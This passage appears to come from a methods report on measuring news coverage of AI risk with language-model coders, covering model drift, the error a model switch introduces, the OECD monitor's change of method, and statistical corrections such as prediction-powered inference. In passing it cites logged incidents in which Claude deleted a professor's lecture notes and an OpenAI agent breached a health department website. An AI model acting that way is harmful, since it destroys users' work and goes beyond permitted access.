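A tracker mostly compares periods. If a coder misses more articles this year than last year, or wrongly includes more, the published line moves even when coverage hasn't changed. This is differential error between months rather than between newspapers, and it can arise in four ways.

The company behind a model may change or withdraw it, and Fang and colleagues warn that commercial models can change without notice. Requesting a dated version avoids most of that risk, but the company can still retire that version. OpenAI calls a model deprecated once it has announced the model's retirement, and the model stops accepting requests when it is shut down. The company's *Deprecation notice* for 2026 lists 23 July as the shutdown date for several dated variants of GPT-4o.

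The tracker's operator may also replace the model, perhaps because a newer one costs less. Rewriting the prompt or splitting a category changes the coding too, even if the model stays the same.

Public language may change too. In a 2021 article, "AI safety" might have meant keeping a future system under human control, while in 2026 it might as easily mean protecting children from chatbots. A coder that treats the phrase as a sign of existential risk would wrongly include more articles every year. New vocabulary can also lower a count. If writers who used to warn of "extinction" start warning of "runaway agents", the model's recall might fall from 90% to 70%. With a false-positive rate of 2%, the measured share would then fall from 10.8% to 8.8% even if the true share stayed at 10%.

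Finally, some articles describe events that happened after the model's training ended. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a case in which Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes. A model trained before Claude's release might take Claude for a human assistant, unless the article explained the name. Another entry described an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department website. An older model might treat the breach as speculation and code the harm as possible rather than actual.

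Switching to a new model usually causes a sudden jump in the trend line, which looks suspicious. New vocabulary and ageing training data are more likely to cause a gradual slope, which is much easier to mistake for a change in opinion.

### Do models give the same labels months later?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early evidence of change, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less responsive to prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. Identifying primes is not coding text, but the result shows that the name "GPT-4" covered versions that behaved differently. If a tracker recorded only that name, its coder could have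 changed in mid-2023 without the operator noticing.

In 2024, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling gave models the same labelling tasks repeatedly over several months. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, the labels varied enough to affect later estimates and their statistical significance. The models' labels also varied more from run to run than human coders' labels did, except for those from a Llama model installed on the researchers' own equipment, which varied less.

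Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that this comparison set several different models against a single pool of crowd workers. Three new research assistants every month might have varied more. This is a fair objection to the claim that people are more consistent, but the models' labels still changed, which is a problem for anyone running a tracker.

Even a few label changes in one direction matter when a category is rare. If a second run changes 20 of 1,000 labels from no to yes, a 6% share rises to 8%.

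Benoit and colleagues, who averaged scores over several models, got steadier results. They scored party manifestos in August and September 2024 and again in December, and repeated the work with three open-weight models. The table gives the correlations between the averaged scores.

| Issue | Commercial models, about three months apart | Commercial and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 0.98 | 0.96 |
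| Economy | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Social policy | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Immigration | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Environment | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Decentralisation | 0.69 | 0.78 |

In their summary of the study, Benoit and colleagues write that the repeat correlated above 0.95 with the original, which is true of four of the six issues. The versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed between the runs, but the version of Gemini did not. The test therefore covers a modest update as well as the passage of time, but not a jump of several model generations, which a five-year tracker would probably have to make.

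Nor can the correlations show whether scores rose or fell overall, since a constant shift leaves them unchanged. Krippendorff's alpha does fall when scores shift, and Benoit and colleagues report it for each model's agreement with itself. On the economy it was 0.90. Suppose the scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the only difference between runs was that every score moved by d points. For numerical scores, alpha would then be

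α = 1 − d² / (2 × 1.5² + d² / 2)

which is 0.90 when d is about 0.7. An alpha of 0.90 therefore makes a shift much larger than that unlikely. But a shift of half a point on a seven-point scale would still be possible, and in a tracker it would look like a major change in party policy.

A more direct test is to measure the same trend with two models, as *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) did for 243 parties in 26 countries. The odds of incivility rose by 15% for each standard deviation of time with the main model and by 9% with an open model, and the 95% intervals overlap. The paper attributes the smaller slope to the open model's lower precision, which is plausible because a constant error rate flattens a trend. But the slopes would also differ if one model's error rate had changed over the years, and the two figures alone cannot rule that out.

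### A better model and a false rise

Replacing a model with a better one can create a trend where none exists. Suppose existential risk appears in exactly 10% of articles on AI, month after month. The old model has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so it reports

0.70 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 8.8%.

The new model has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%, so it reports

0.90 × 10% + 0.03 × 90% = 11.7%.

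The reported share rises by a third in the month of the switch. The new model is clearly better by the usual measure, with an F1 of 0.83 against the old model's 0.74. But its reported share is less accurate, at 1.7 percentage points too high compared with 1.2 points too low for the old model, because the old model's misses offset more of its false positives.

Correlation wouldn't expose this problem either. If each model's error rates are the same for every newspaper, the old and new models' results correlate at exactly 1, so an operator could report that correlation accurately and still publish a false rise of a third.

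### Coding the same articles with both models

The break becomes visible when both models code the same articles. Say the operator draws 1,000 articles at random from the last three months before the switch. If the models make their errors independently, the results should look roughly like this:

| | New model: yes | New model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model: yes | 64 | 24 | 88 |
| Old model: no | 53 | 859 | 912 |
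| Total | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

Because the articles are identical, the difference between 88 and 117 must come from the models. Chance still affects which articles are in the sample. With b articles that only the new model marks yes and c that only the old one does, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n)

or about 8.7 articles here. The gap is therefore 2.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 4.6. That is wide, but it is enough to show that the switch itself raises the line. A few thousand articles would give a more precise figure at little extra cost.

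The operator can then publish both lines for the overlapping months and mark the break on the chart. Joining them into one line is harder, because multiplying the old figures by 11.7 / 8.8 would be right only when the true share is 10%. In a month with no relevant articles, the old model would label 2% of articles relevant and the new one 3%, a ratio of 1.5.

The comparison doesn't show which model is right, and in this example both shares are wrong. Cheng and colleagues warn that nobody can interpret a discrepancy between models without first controlling measurement error. The 77 articles on which the models disagree are a good place for human readers to start, but the errors that both models make will be among the other 923.

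An operator can code the same texts with the old and new models only while the old one is still available. OpenAI gave about three months' notice before removing one GPT-4o variant from its API in February 2026, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. That is enough time to code this overlap if the operator has kept the texts and starts before the shutdown date.

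Replacing a model is less disruptive when several models code the same texts. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) uses a panel of models, each fixed to a dated version, and gives them all the same prompt and input. The study treats disagreement among them as a sign that a manifesto's position is uncertain. A tracker could use the same arrangement to check whether a model change caused a jump in its trend line. If the line rises in the month when the operator replaces one model, but the unchanged models show no rise, the replacement is the likely cause.

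### The OECD's change of method

In November 2024, the OECD's incident monitor replaced traditional machine learning with language models as its method of classification. The OECD says it is recoding older incidents and hazards with the new method for consistency, but according to its methodology page, that work was still in progress in early December 2026, two years after the switch.

The switch matters for any claim about growth between 2022 and 2025, because it happened during that period. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD paper published in February, uses the monitor's data to track 14 themes, including privacy, cyberattacks and child safety. Its abstract doesn't mention the change of method, and neither the abstract nor the methodology page shows that the OECD had already recoded the earlier years. Unless it had, the 2022 and 2025 figures come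 from different coders.

The paper reports whether each theme's share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. Using shares removes the effect of switching classifiers only if the switch affects every theme equally. Suppose there are always 100 true reports about deepfakes and 100 about privacy. The old classifier finds 80 of each, and the new one finds 95 about deepfakes and 75 about privacy. The share about deepfakes rises from 50% to 56% even though the news has not changed.

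Recoding can introduce its own distortion. The methodology page describes recoding incidents and hazards that the OECD had already collected. If the recoding excludes events that the old classifier rejected, older entries have to pass two classifiers and newer ones only one. If there were 100 real incidents every year and each classifier independently found 90% of them, the recoded years would show 81 incidents and the later years 90. False alarms would widen the gap because fewer of them would pass both classifiers. Running the new method on all the old AI events from Event Registry, including the rejected ones, would avoid this problem.

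The new method may also have changed since 2024. The explanations the OECD published beside its entries in late 2026 refer to "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", which are not among the three labels on the methodology page. If the OECD added those categories after the switch, the total may now exclude some events that would once have counted as hazards.

The hazard label also covers more than a strict reading of the OECD's definition might suggest, including some statements of concern. In November 2026 the monitor listed Norway's restrictions on data centres as a hazard, because of the energy they use. In December it listed a warning by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction. A rising count of hazards could therefore mean that more people are giving warnings, or that journalists now connect AI with electricity prices.

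The monitor grew from about 18,935 entries around 10 November to about 19,660 around 5 December, or roughly 29 a day. This is much closer to the methodology page's figure of 30 a day than to its other figure of 10, although some of the additions may be recoded older items. At 29 a day, the OECD would have added more than 21,000 entries since the switch to the new method, which is more than the monitor's entire total. The pace has therefore probably increased since the switch, unless the OECD has removed many entries.

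In late 2026, the monitor's front page showed incidents falling as a share of AI news, whereas OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation from January, described that share as stable. Both could be true of different periods. The share also depends on which events Event Registry tags as AI-related, so a broader set of tags could lower it even if the number of incidents stayed the same. Coding a sample of events from 2022 to 2026 with both the old and new methods, including rejected events, would show how much of the trend comes from the change in method.

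### What fixed open weights solve

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can keep the files and run the same model ten years later, because no company can update or withdraw that copy. Benoit and colleagues archived all three of their open-weight models. Their run with those models took a day and cost about $300, compared with three days and about $1,100 for the commercial run, though the commercial run also produced more scores per manifesto.

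Results can be hard to repeat even when the model's weights are fixed. Fang and colleagues list small differences in settings and computing environment among the remaining obstacles. The operator also has to preserve the prompt, the search terms and the software that extracts the labels.

The bigger drawback is that a frozen model doesn't learn new words. The training data of a model from 2024 doesn't include a product that appeared in 2026, so the model's recall may fall a little every year. Recoding the archive with the same model won't reveal the decline, because it will return nearly the same labels as before. Freezing the model therefore avoids the sudden change in results that a replacement causes, but it can leave a gradual one that is harder to notice. The operator can add new product names to the prompt, but that also changes the coding and calls for another overlap.

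It therefore makes sense to keep a frozen model running alongside a newer one and have both code a sample of old and new articles every few months. If the gap between their results widens only on the new articles, the old model may be becoming less accurate, or coverage may have grown. In the example of the two models, the gap would widen from 2.9 to 4.8 points if the true share doubled from 10% to 20%, even if both models' error rates stayed the same. To tell these explanations apart, the operator needs people to code fresh samples from each period.

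## How to validate a tracker and correct its figures

A researcher can use a validation sample to measure a model's errors and then correct the published share. How well this works depends on several decisions made before anyone codes the sample.

### Fix the claim and pilot the codebook

A claim about a trend can be checked only if it specifies the texts, the category and the comparison, as in "a larger share of AI articles in British national newspapers mentioned human extinction in 2026 than in 2025". "Worry about AI is growing" is too vague to validate. To support the claim about extinction, the researcher needs the model's error rates for both years. Comparing tabloids with broadsheets requires error rates for both kinds of newspaper, and a claim about warnings requires human labels for stance as well as topic. The validation plan should also state the smallest difference worth reporting,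 because that determines how many texts people have to code.

For the pilot, Nakamura and colleagues recommend coding a small random sample by hand to learn how often the codebook gives a clear answer, and revising the rules where it doesn't. The researcher then runs several models on further batches and reads the texts they disagree on, since these are more likely than random texts to expose a gap in the rules. The researcher stops revising when clearer instructions no longer settle the disagreements. At this stage, the researcher should also drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another.

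Texts from the pilot don't belong in the validation sample. If the researcher wrote a rule to deal with a particular article, the model will probably get that article right. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains more generally that when researchers use the same data to build a predictor and to measure its errors, the errors look too small and the confidence intervals come out too narrow. Picking the best of ten prompts on the validation sample causes a milder version of the same problem.

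### Sample the rejected texts too

The correction method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) requires the researcher to know every text's probability of selection for human coding, and no text's probability may be zero. If people code a random 500 of 100,000 articles, each article has a probability of 0.5%.

When a tracker filters its texts, it is easy to break this rule by sampling only from those that passed. Suppose a filter passes 100,000 of a million AI articles to the model, and people code a random 300 of the 900,000 it rejected. If 3 of the 300 discuss extinction, the filter has lost about 9,000 relevant articles, perhaps as many as the model found. The 95% interval runs from about 1,900 to 26,000. Even if none of the 300 discussed extinction, the filter could have lost as many as 9,000. A researcher who can't check the rejected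 articles can limit the claim to the articles that passed.

A simple random sample will contain few examples of a rare category. If 2% of articles discuss extinction, a sample of 500 will contain about ten that do. The researcher can get more by oversampling articles that the model marked as discussing extinction, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

For example, a model marks 3,000 of 100,000 articles yes and 97,000 no, and people code 250 from each group. Each coded yes stands for 12 articles and each coded no for 388. If people confirm 150 of the yeses and find one relevant article among the noes, the estimated number of relevant articles is

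150 × 12 + 1 × 388 = 2,188, or 2.2%.

Without weights, the share would appear to be 30% and the model's recall 99% (150 of 151). The weighted estimate of recall is 82% (1,800 of 2,188).

That recall figure depends on a single article that people found among the 250 noes. If they had found none, recall would have been 100%, and if they had found three, it would have been 61%. Oversampling the yeses therefore gives a good estimate of precision but not of recall. To improve the estimate of recall, the researcher can put the noes that are most likely to be mistakes in a separate group and sample that group more heavily. It could include articles that contain the word "extinction" or on which several models disagree. The other noes still need some chance of selection.

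### How people should code the sample

At least two people, and preferably three, should code each text separately without seeing the model's label. A coder who knows the model marked a borderline article as existential risk may be swayed to agree, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. It also helps to mix articles from different years, because if coders work through 2025 first and become stricter as they go, their labels will contain a false trend.

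Coders' views on AI risk may affect their labels. When an executive says that AI "could go very badly for humanity", a coder who expects a catastrophe may take it as a reference to extinction, while a sceptic may take it as marketing. If all the coders work for AI safety organisations, they could agree closely and still share a bias, and any correction based on their labels would have the same bias.

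It is safer to recruit coders with different views, ask about those views after the coding is finished, and compare their results. If worried coders find extinction in 11% of articles and sceptics find it in 7%, a published average of 9% hides a disagreement that readers should know about. The disagreement may also mean the codebook is loose, in which case the researcher can tighten it and draw a new sample.

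### Report errors by group and period

A single accuracy score for the whole tracker is little help in judging a comparison between groups or periods. For each category, readers need the number of human-coded texts, precision, recall and the false-positive rate, reported separately for each group or period being compared.

This takes more coding than most projects plan for. The gap that Allaham and colleagues found between right-biased and left-biased outlets could come from a difference of about 2.5 points in the false-positive rate. People would have to code about 300 irrelevant articles from each kind of outlet to measure such a difference to within 2.5 points, and about 1,900 to measure it to within one point.

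A tracker also needs new human labels in every period, because a sample from 2025 can't show how well the model codes the language of 2026. An affordable option is to have people code 125 random articles every quarter. One quarter's sample would reveal only a large change in the model's errors, but a full year's sample of 500 could reveal smaller ones. When the operator changes the model, people should also code some of the articles that both the old and new models have coded.

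### Swap the names

A name-swap test can isolate the effect of a company's name on how the model codes a text. The researcher takes a few hundred texts, makes copies in which only the name differs, and has the model code every copy, as in the Austrian experiment with party names. A random sample can't isolate this effect because articles about OpenAI and articles about Google differ in many ways besides the company's name.

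For companies, useful versions of the text include two or three with different real names, one with an invented name and one with "the company". The names of products and executives have to change to match, since an article about "Google's ChatGPT" would mainly test how the model handles a mistake. Famous events are poor choices because the model may recognise the real company from the details. The researcher can swap speakers' names in the same way.

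Suppose a model codes 400 articles for whether the company caused harm, once with Anthropic's name and once with OpenAI's. It finds harm in 18 articles only when they name OpenAI and in 6 only when they name Anthropic. The net difference is 12 articles, or 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 5.4. If the 24 changes had split evenly, they would have been noise, not a bias towards either company. Coding some articles twice without changing the name shows how many labels change anyway.

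The test needs no human labels, so it is easy to repeat after every change of model or prompt. It doesn't show which label is correct. If the test reveals a bias that matters to the claim, the researcher can replace the names before coding, although the model may still infer the original names from context.

### Correct the share with recall and specificity

Once people have measured a model's errors, there are several ways to correct its figures. The oldest uses recall and specificity. Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate, or the share of irrelevant texts that the model correctly leaves out. Written with specificity, the earlier formula for the share that a model reports is

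reported share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Moving everything without the true share to the left gives

reported share + specificity − 1 = true share × (recall + specificity − 1)

and therefore

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If a model labels 12% of texts as positive and has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true share is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. With a specificity of 0.93, it is 0.05 / 0.73, or 6.8%. This two-point drop in specificity lowers the corrected share by more than a quarter. At a specificity of 0.88, the corrected share is zero, because false positives alone would produce the whole 12%. At lower specificities it is negative, which means the error rates can't be right for these texts.

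This sensitivity to specificity is a serious problem in practice. If people code 455 irrelevant articles and the model gets 95% of them right, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 0.93 to 0.97. Over that range, the corrected share rises from 6.8% to 11.7%. Recall matters less for a rare category. With specificity at 0.95, the corrected share is 10.8% if recall is 0.70 and 8.2% if recall is 0.90.

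Medical researchers have long dealt with the same difficulty in screening tests. Egami and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by Levy and Kass on screening for bacteria in urine as an early example of this kind of correction.

### Prediction-powered inference

A more direct approach is to subtract the human share from the model's share in the sample, then subtract that difference from the tracker's figure. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for averages, regressions and other statistics.

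Take a model that marks 12% of 100,000 articles as discussing extinction. People code a random 500 of them, with these results:

| | People: yes | People: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 35 | 23 | 58 |
| Model: no | 10 | 432 | 442 |
| Total | 45 | 455 | 500 |

In the sample, the model's share is 11.6% and the human share is 9.0%, so the model is 2.6 points too high. The corrected share for all 100,000 articles is

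12.0% − 2.6% = 9.4%.

The 95% interval is

± 1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / 500 + variance of the model's labels / 100,000)

Each error is the model's label minus the human label, so it is 1 for the 23 false positives, −1 for the 10 misses and 0 for everything else. The variance of these values is 0.065, and the variance of the model's labels is 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.106. The interval is therefore plus or minus 2.2 points.

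The 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 9.0%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Using the model on all 100,000 articles narrows that margin by only 0.3 points, about as much as having people code another 120 articles would.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, gives every article a corrected label. For an article that nobody coded, this is simply a prediction. For one that people coded, it is

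prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of selection

With 500 of 100,000 articles selected at random, the probability is 1/200, so every error in the sample counts 200 times. If the prediction is the model's own label, the total is

12,000 + 200 × 10 − 200 × 23 = 9,400 articles,

or 9.4%, the same answer as before. The corrected label of a single article can be absurd (it is −199 for a false positive), but the average is right. Because the formula contains each article's probability of selection, it also works when the researcher has oversampled some articles.

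The correction can use a better prediction than the model's own label. In the sample, people confirmed 60% of the articles the model had marked relevant and found that 2.3% of those it had marked irrelevant were relevant. Using 0.60 and 0.023 as the predictions, instead of 1 and 0, gives an estimate of about 9.2%, plus or minus 1.9 points. Egami and colleagues divide the human-coded sample into parts and compute the predictions for each part from the others, so that no article contributes to its own prediction.

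The table compares the options for this sample.

| Method | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 12.0% | ± 0.2 points |
| Human sample alone | 9.0% | ± 2.5 |
| Recall and specificity | 9.6% | ± 3.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.4% | ± 2.2 |
| Design-based supervised learning, with improved predictions | 9.2% | ± 1.9 |

The uncorrected figure has by far the narrowest interval, but it is the only one likely to be wrong by several points. Its interval accounts for chance variation in which articles appeared but not for the model's mistakes.

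The correction with recall and specificity does worse here than using the human sample alone, but it can still work when the true share changes, as long as recall and specificity don't. If the model reports 15% the following month and people code nothing new, this correction gives 13.7%, while subtracting the old 2.6 points gives 12.4%. Only the 13.7% would be right if recall and specificity had stayed the same. A new human-coded sample avoids that assumption.

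### Why the gain is small and when it grows

The gain is small in this example because the model makes almost as many mistakes (33) as there are relevant articles in the sample (45). A program that marked every article "no" would make 45 mistakes. The width of the human-only interval depends mostly on the number of relevant articles, while that of the prediction-powered interval depends mostly on the number of mistakes. With more than about 41 mistakes, the prediction-powered interval would be wider than the human-only one.

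*PPI++* (2023) acknowledges this weakness in the original method and offers a version that relies less on the model when its predictions are poor. In the example, this version would give nearly the same result as the improved predictions in the table.

A better model that made only 8 mistakes in the sample, four of each kind, would shrink the interval to plus or minus 1.1 points. Without a model, people would have to code about 2,500 articles to get an interval that narrow. The correction also helps more when the category is common. If half the articles were relevant and the model still made 33 mistakes, the correction would roughly halve the interval, from plus or minus 4.4 points to plus or minus 2.3.

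Coding more articles with the model hardly helps once the sample is large. Going from 100,000 articles to ten million would narrow the interval in the example by about a hundredth of a point. The correction formulas still hold for large samples, although Stolwijk and colleagues say that corrections of this kind only work for small to medium-sized ones.

More human labels help. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many are needed. Under these formulas, the model doesn't reduce that number when its predictions are uninformative. In the example, an interval of plus or minus one point would take about 2,600 human labels with prediction-powered inference and about 3,100 without the model.

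Egami and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They used Flan-UL2, an open model from 2023, to estimate the share of texts in each category for 17 tasks, then corrected the shares with 100 human labels per task. On misinformation, the model labelled 78% of texts correctly, yet its uncorrected share was off by 9 points and the 95% interval almost never contained the true value. Correction reduced the typical error to 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxicity, where the model labelled only 57% of texts correctly, the typical error was 4.9 points after correction and 5.0 for the human labels alone.

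These methods assume nothing about the model's errors, however biased, but they do assume that the human-coded sample comes from the same texts as the published figure. Egami and colleagues designed their method for collections that are complete before coding starts. A tracker keeps adding texts, so its operator can treat each quarter or year as a separate collection with its own sample.

Differences between periods are harder to measure than the share in a single period. If the share is 9.4% one year and 12% the next, each plus or minus about 2.2 points, the difference is 2.6 points, plus or minus about 3.2, so the rise could be due to chance.

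### A test of 21 methods

Baumann and colleagues tested how well human labels protect researchers from wrong conclusions, using the same tasks and hypotheses that produced their 31% error rate for GPT-4o. They varied three choices:

- Which texts people code. These were random texts, the ones on which the model reported the least confidence, or mostly ones that a separate program expected the model to get wrong.
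- How to use the human labels. The researchers analysed them alone, mixed them in with the model's labels, or used them to correct the model's labels.
- Which model to use. It was a random one, GPT-4o, or whichever did best on the human-coded texts.

The last choice doesn't arise when the human labels are analysed alone, which leaves 3 + 3 × 2 × 3, or 21, methods.

Using 100 human labels and no model produced false positives in about 10% of the cases where no real difference existed. Mixing human and model labels without a correction produced them in 30% to 38% of those cases. This is unsurprising, because replacing 100 of the model's labels in a collection of 10,000 texts leaves 99% of them unchanged. Corrections reduced the false positive rate to about the level for human labels alone. One correction, confidence-driven inference, reduced it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

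But corrections also raised the share of real differences that researchers missed, by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. This is partly because using the uncorrected mixture means treating thousands of model labels as correct, which makes its intervals far too narrow. Researchers who use it therefore find many differences, both real and false.

With only 100 human labels, a test rarely finds a difference of any kind, so the low false-positive rate is weak evidence of reliability. At that sample size, a share of 9% has an interval of plus or minus 5.6 points. Labels assigned at random produced false positives in only 8% of cases, but they missed 93% of the real differences.

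With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%, which was better on average than any method that used a model, including the corrected ones. This doesn't mean a tracker should give up on models, because Baumann and colleagues' collections had at most about 10,000 texts, and for some tasks people had coded up to 70% of them. The conclusion from 70% of the texts usually matches the conclusion from all of them, but 1,000 human labels would cover only 1% of a tracker's 100,000 articles.

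The result is still surprising, since corrections should in theory do at least as well as human labels alone when samples are large, though they may be less stable when samples are small. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that design-based supervised learning did worse than prediction-powered inference on one misinformation dataset at every sample size. The paper could not establish why, but suggests that dividing by small probabilities may have made the estimates unstable.

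In Baumann and colleagues' test, it made little difference which texts people coded. Using the human-coded sample to choose the best model lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. The number of human labels and whether the researcher corrected for errors mattered more.

### When the human labels are wrong

Every correction so far relies on the human labels being correct. If people wrongly mark 10 of the 500 articles in the example as discussing extinction, the corrected share will be 2 points too high, and the interval will not account for this error.

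*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses errors in the human labels by adding a second correction inside the first. Ordinary coders label the sample, and a more trusted adjudicator then labels part of it, again chosen with known probabilities. For example, if two coders disagreed on 40 of the 500 articles, the adjudicator could decide all 40, plus a random fifth of the 460 on which they agreed. Each agreed label that the adjudicator overturned would count as five, because only a fifth of them were checked. The method still needs the adjudicator's labels to be correct, but not the coders', and the adjudicator reads 132 articles instead of 500.

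It may be possible to do without trusted labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction based on several imperfect measurements of the same texts. Any such method relies on an assumption about how their errors are related. That assumption is risky if the measurements come from language models, because the models in Stolwijk and colleagues' study shared an interpretation of the harder texts.

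### Publish a range for ambiguous texts

Adjudication can't settle the label for some texts, because the codebook allows more than one reading and neither is the correct one. For these, Nakamura and colleagues propose ambiguity-aware bounds. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as a no, and the upper bound counts every one as a yes. If 8% of articles clearly discuss extinction and another 6% are ambiguous, the share that discusses extinction is between 8% and 14%.

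It would take too long for people to judge the ambiguity of 100,000 articles, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among models as a stand-in and correct it with a random sample. If the models disagree enough to flag 9% of all the articles as ambiguous, and in a random 500 they flag 44 while people judge only 29 to be ambiguous, the corrected share is

9% − (44 − 29) / 500 = 6%.

Treating a clear text as ambiguous makes the range wider than necessary, but treating an ambiguous text as clear can make the range so narrow that it excludes a reasonable answer. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise calling a text ambiguous whenever a defensible alternative label can't be ruled out.

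The simplest version of the method assumes that the labels for unambiguous texts are correct. The range leaves out sampling uncertainty, so it isn't a confidence interval. The researcher has to add that uncertainty to both ends, which could turn 8% to 14% into something like 6% to 17%. If many texts are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful, in which case the codebook needs more work.

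Ranges can still support a claim about change. If the range is 8% to 14% one year and 17% to 22% the next, then, sampling error aside, the share has risen however the ambiguous articles are counted. If the second range is 10% to 17%, any apparent rise may depend on how coders read those articles.

### Testing whether a model can replace a human coder

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a yes-or-no test of whether a researcher can justify using a model instead of another human coder. It needs at least three people who have coded the same 50 to 100 texts, and it works like this:

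1. Set one person aside. For each text, check whether the model or that person agrees more with the remaining coders. A tie counts for both.
2. Calculate the share of texts on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained coders and 0.2 for experts.
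4. Repeat this for every coder. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt. In the dataset most like a media tracker's, four trained coders had answered yes-or-no questions about the framing of climate articles. Both GPT models and both Gemini models beat all four coders on that dataset.

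The standard test is unreliable for rare categories, though. Suppose three experts agree on all of 100 articles, 6 of which discuss extinction. A program that marks every article "no" does as well as each expert on 94 articles and worse on 6, so its share is 0.94 and the expert's is 1.00. That gap is well within the test's allowance of 0.2, so the program passes without finding any of the 6 relevant articles. Calderon and colleagues describe a modification for unbalanced categories, which anyone coding existential risk would need.

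The program that always answers no would fail a successor test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026). The test starts with three human labels per text and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the model's label and recalculates alpha. It repeats this on many random resamples of the texts. The model passes if disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, reliably rises by no more than 10%. For instance, when the human alpha is 0.60, the mixed group's alpha has to stay above 0.56. Different people can also code different texts, which suits projects with many part-time coders.

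Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets that included text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. High agreement among people did not guarantee that a model would pass, since no model passed on a dataset about loneliness where people had an alpha of 0.90. About 100 texts were often enough, but yes-or-no categories, which most trackers use, need more.

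The test means little when human coders barely agree with each other. A model that answered at random could pass when the coders' alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which is still far below the usual minimum of 0.667.

Both tests use the coders' shared judgement as the standard and don't require a correct label for every text. They therefore can't detect a mistake that the model and the coders share, and they favour whichever view most of the coders hold. Omar and colleagues ran simulations with a larger and a smaller group of coders. Models that coded like the larger group usually passed, but those that coded like the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. If most of a project's coders are sceptical about AI risk, a model that codes like a sceptic has an advantage. Omar and colleagues suggest running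 the test separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per text from each group.

Passing doesn't make a tracker's figures correct either. Baumann and colleagues found that models passing the original test could still lead to wrong conclusions in later analysis. Coder B in the earlier two-newspaper example would probably pass both tests, yet it reported a five-point gap where none existed.
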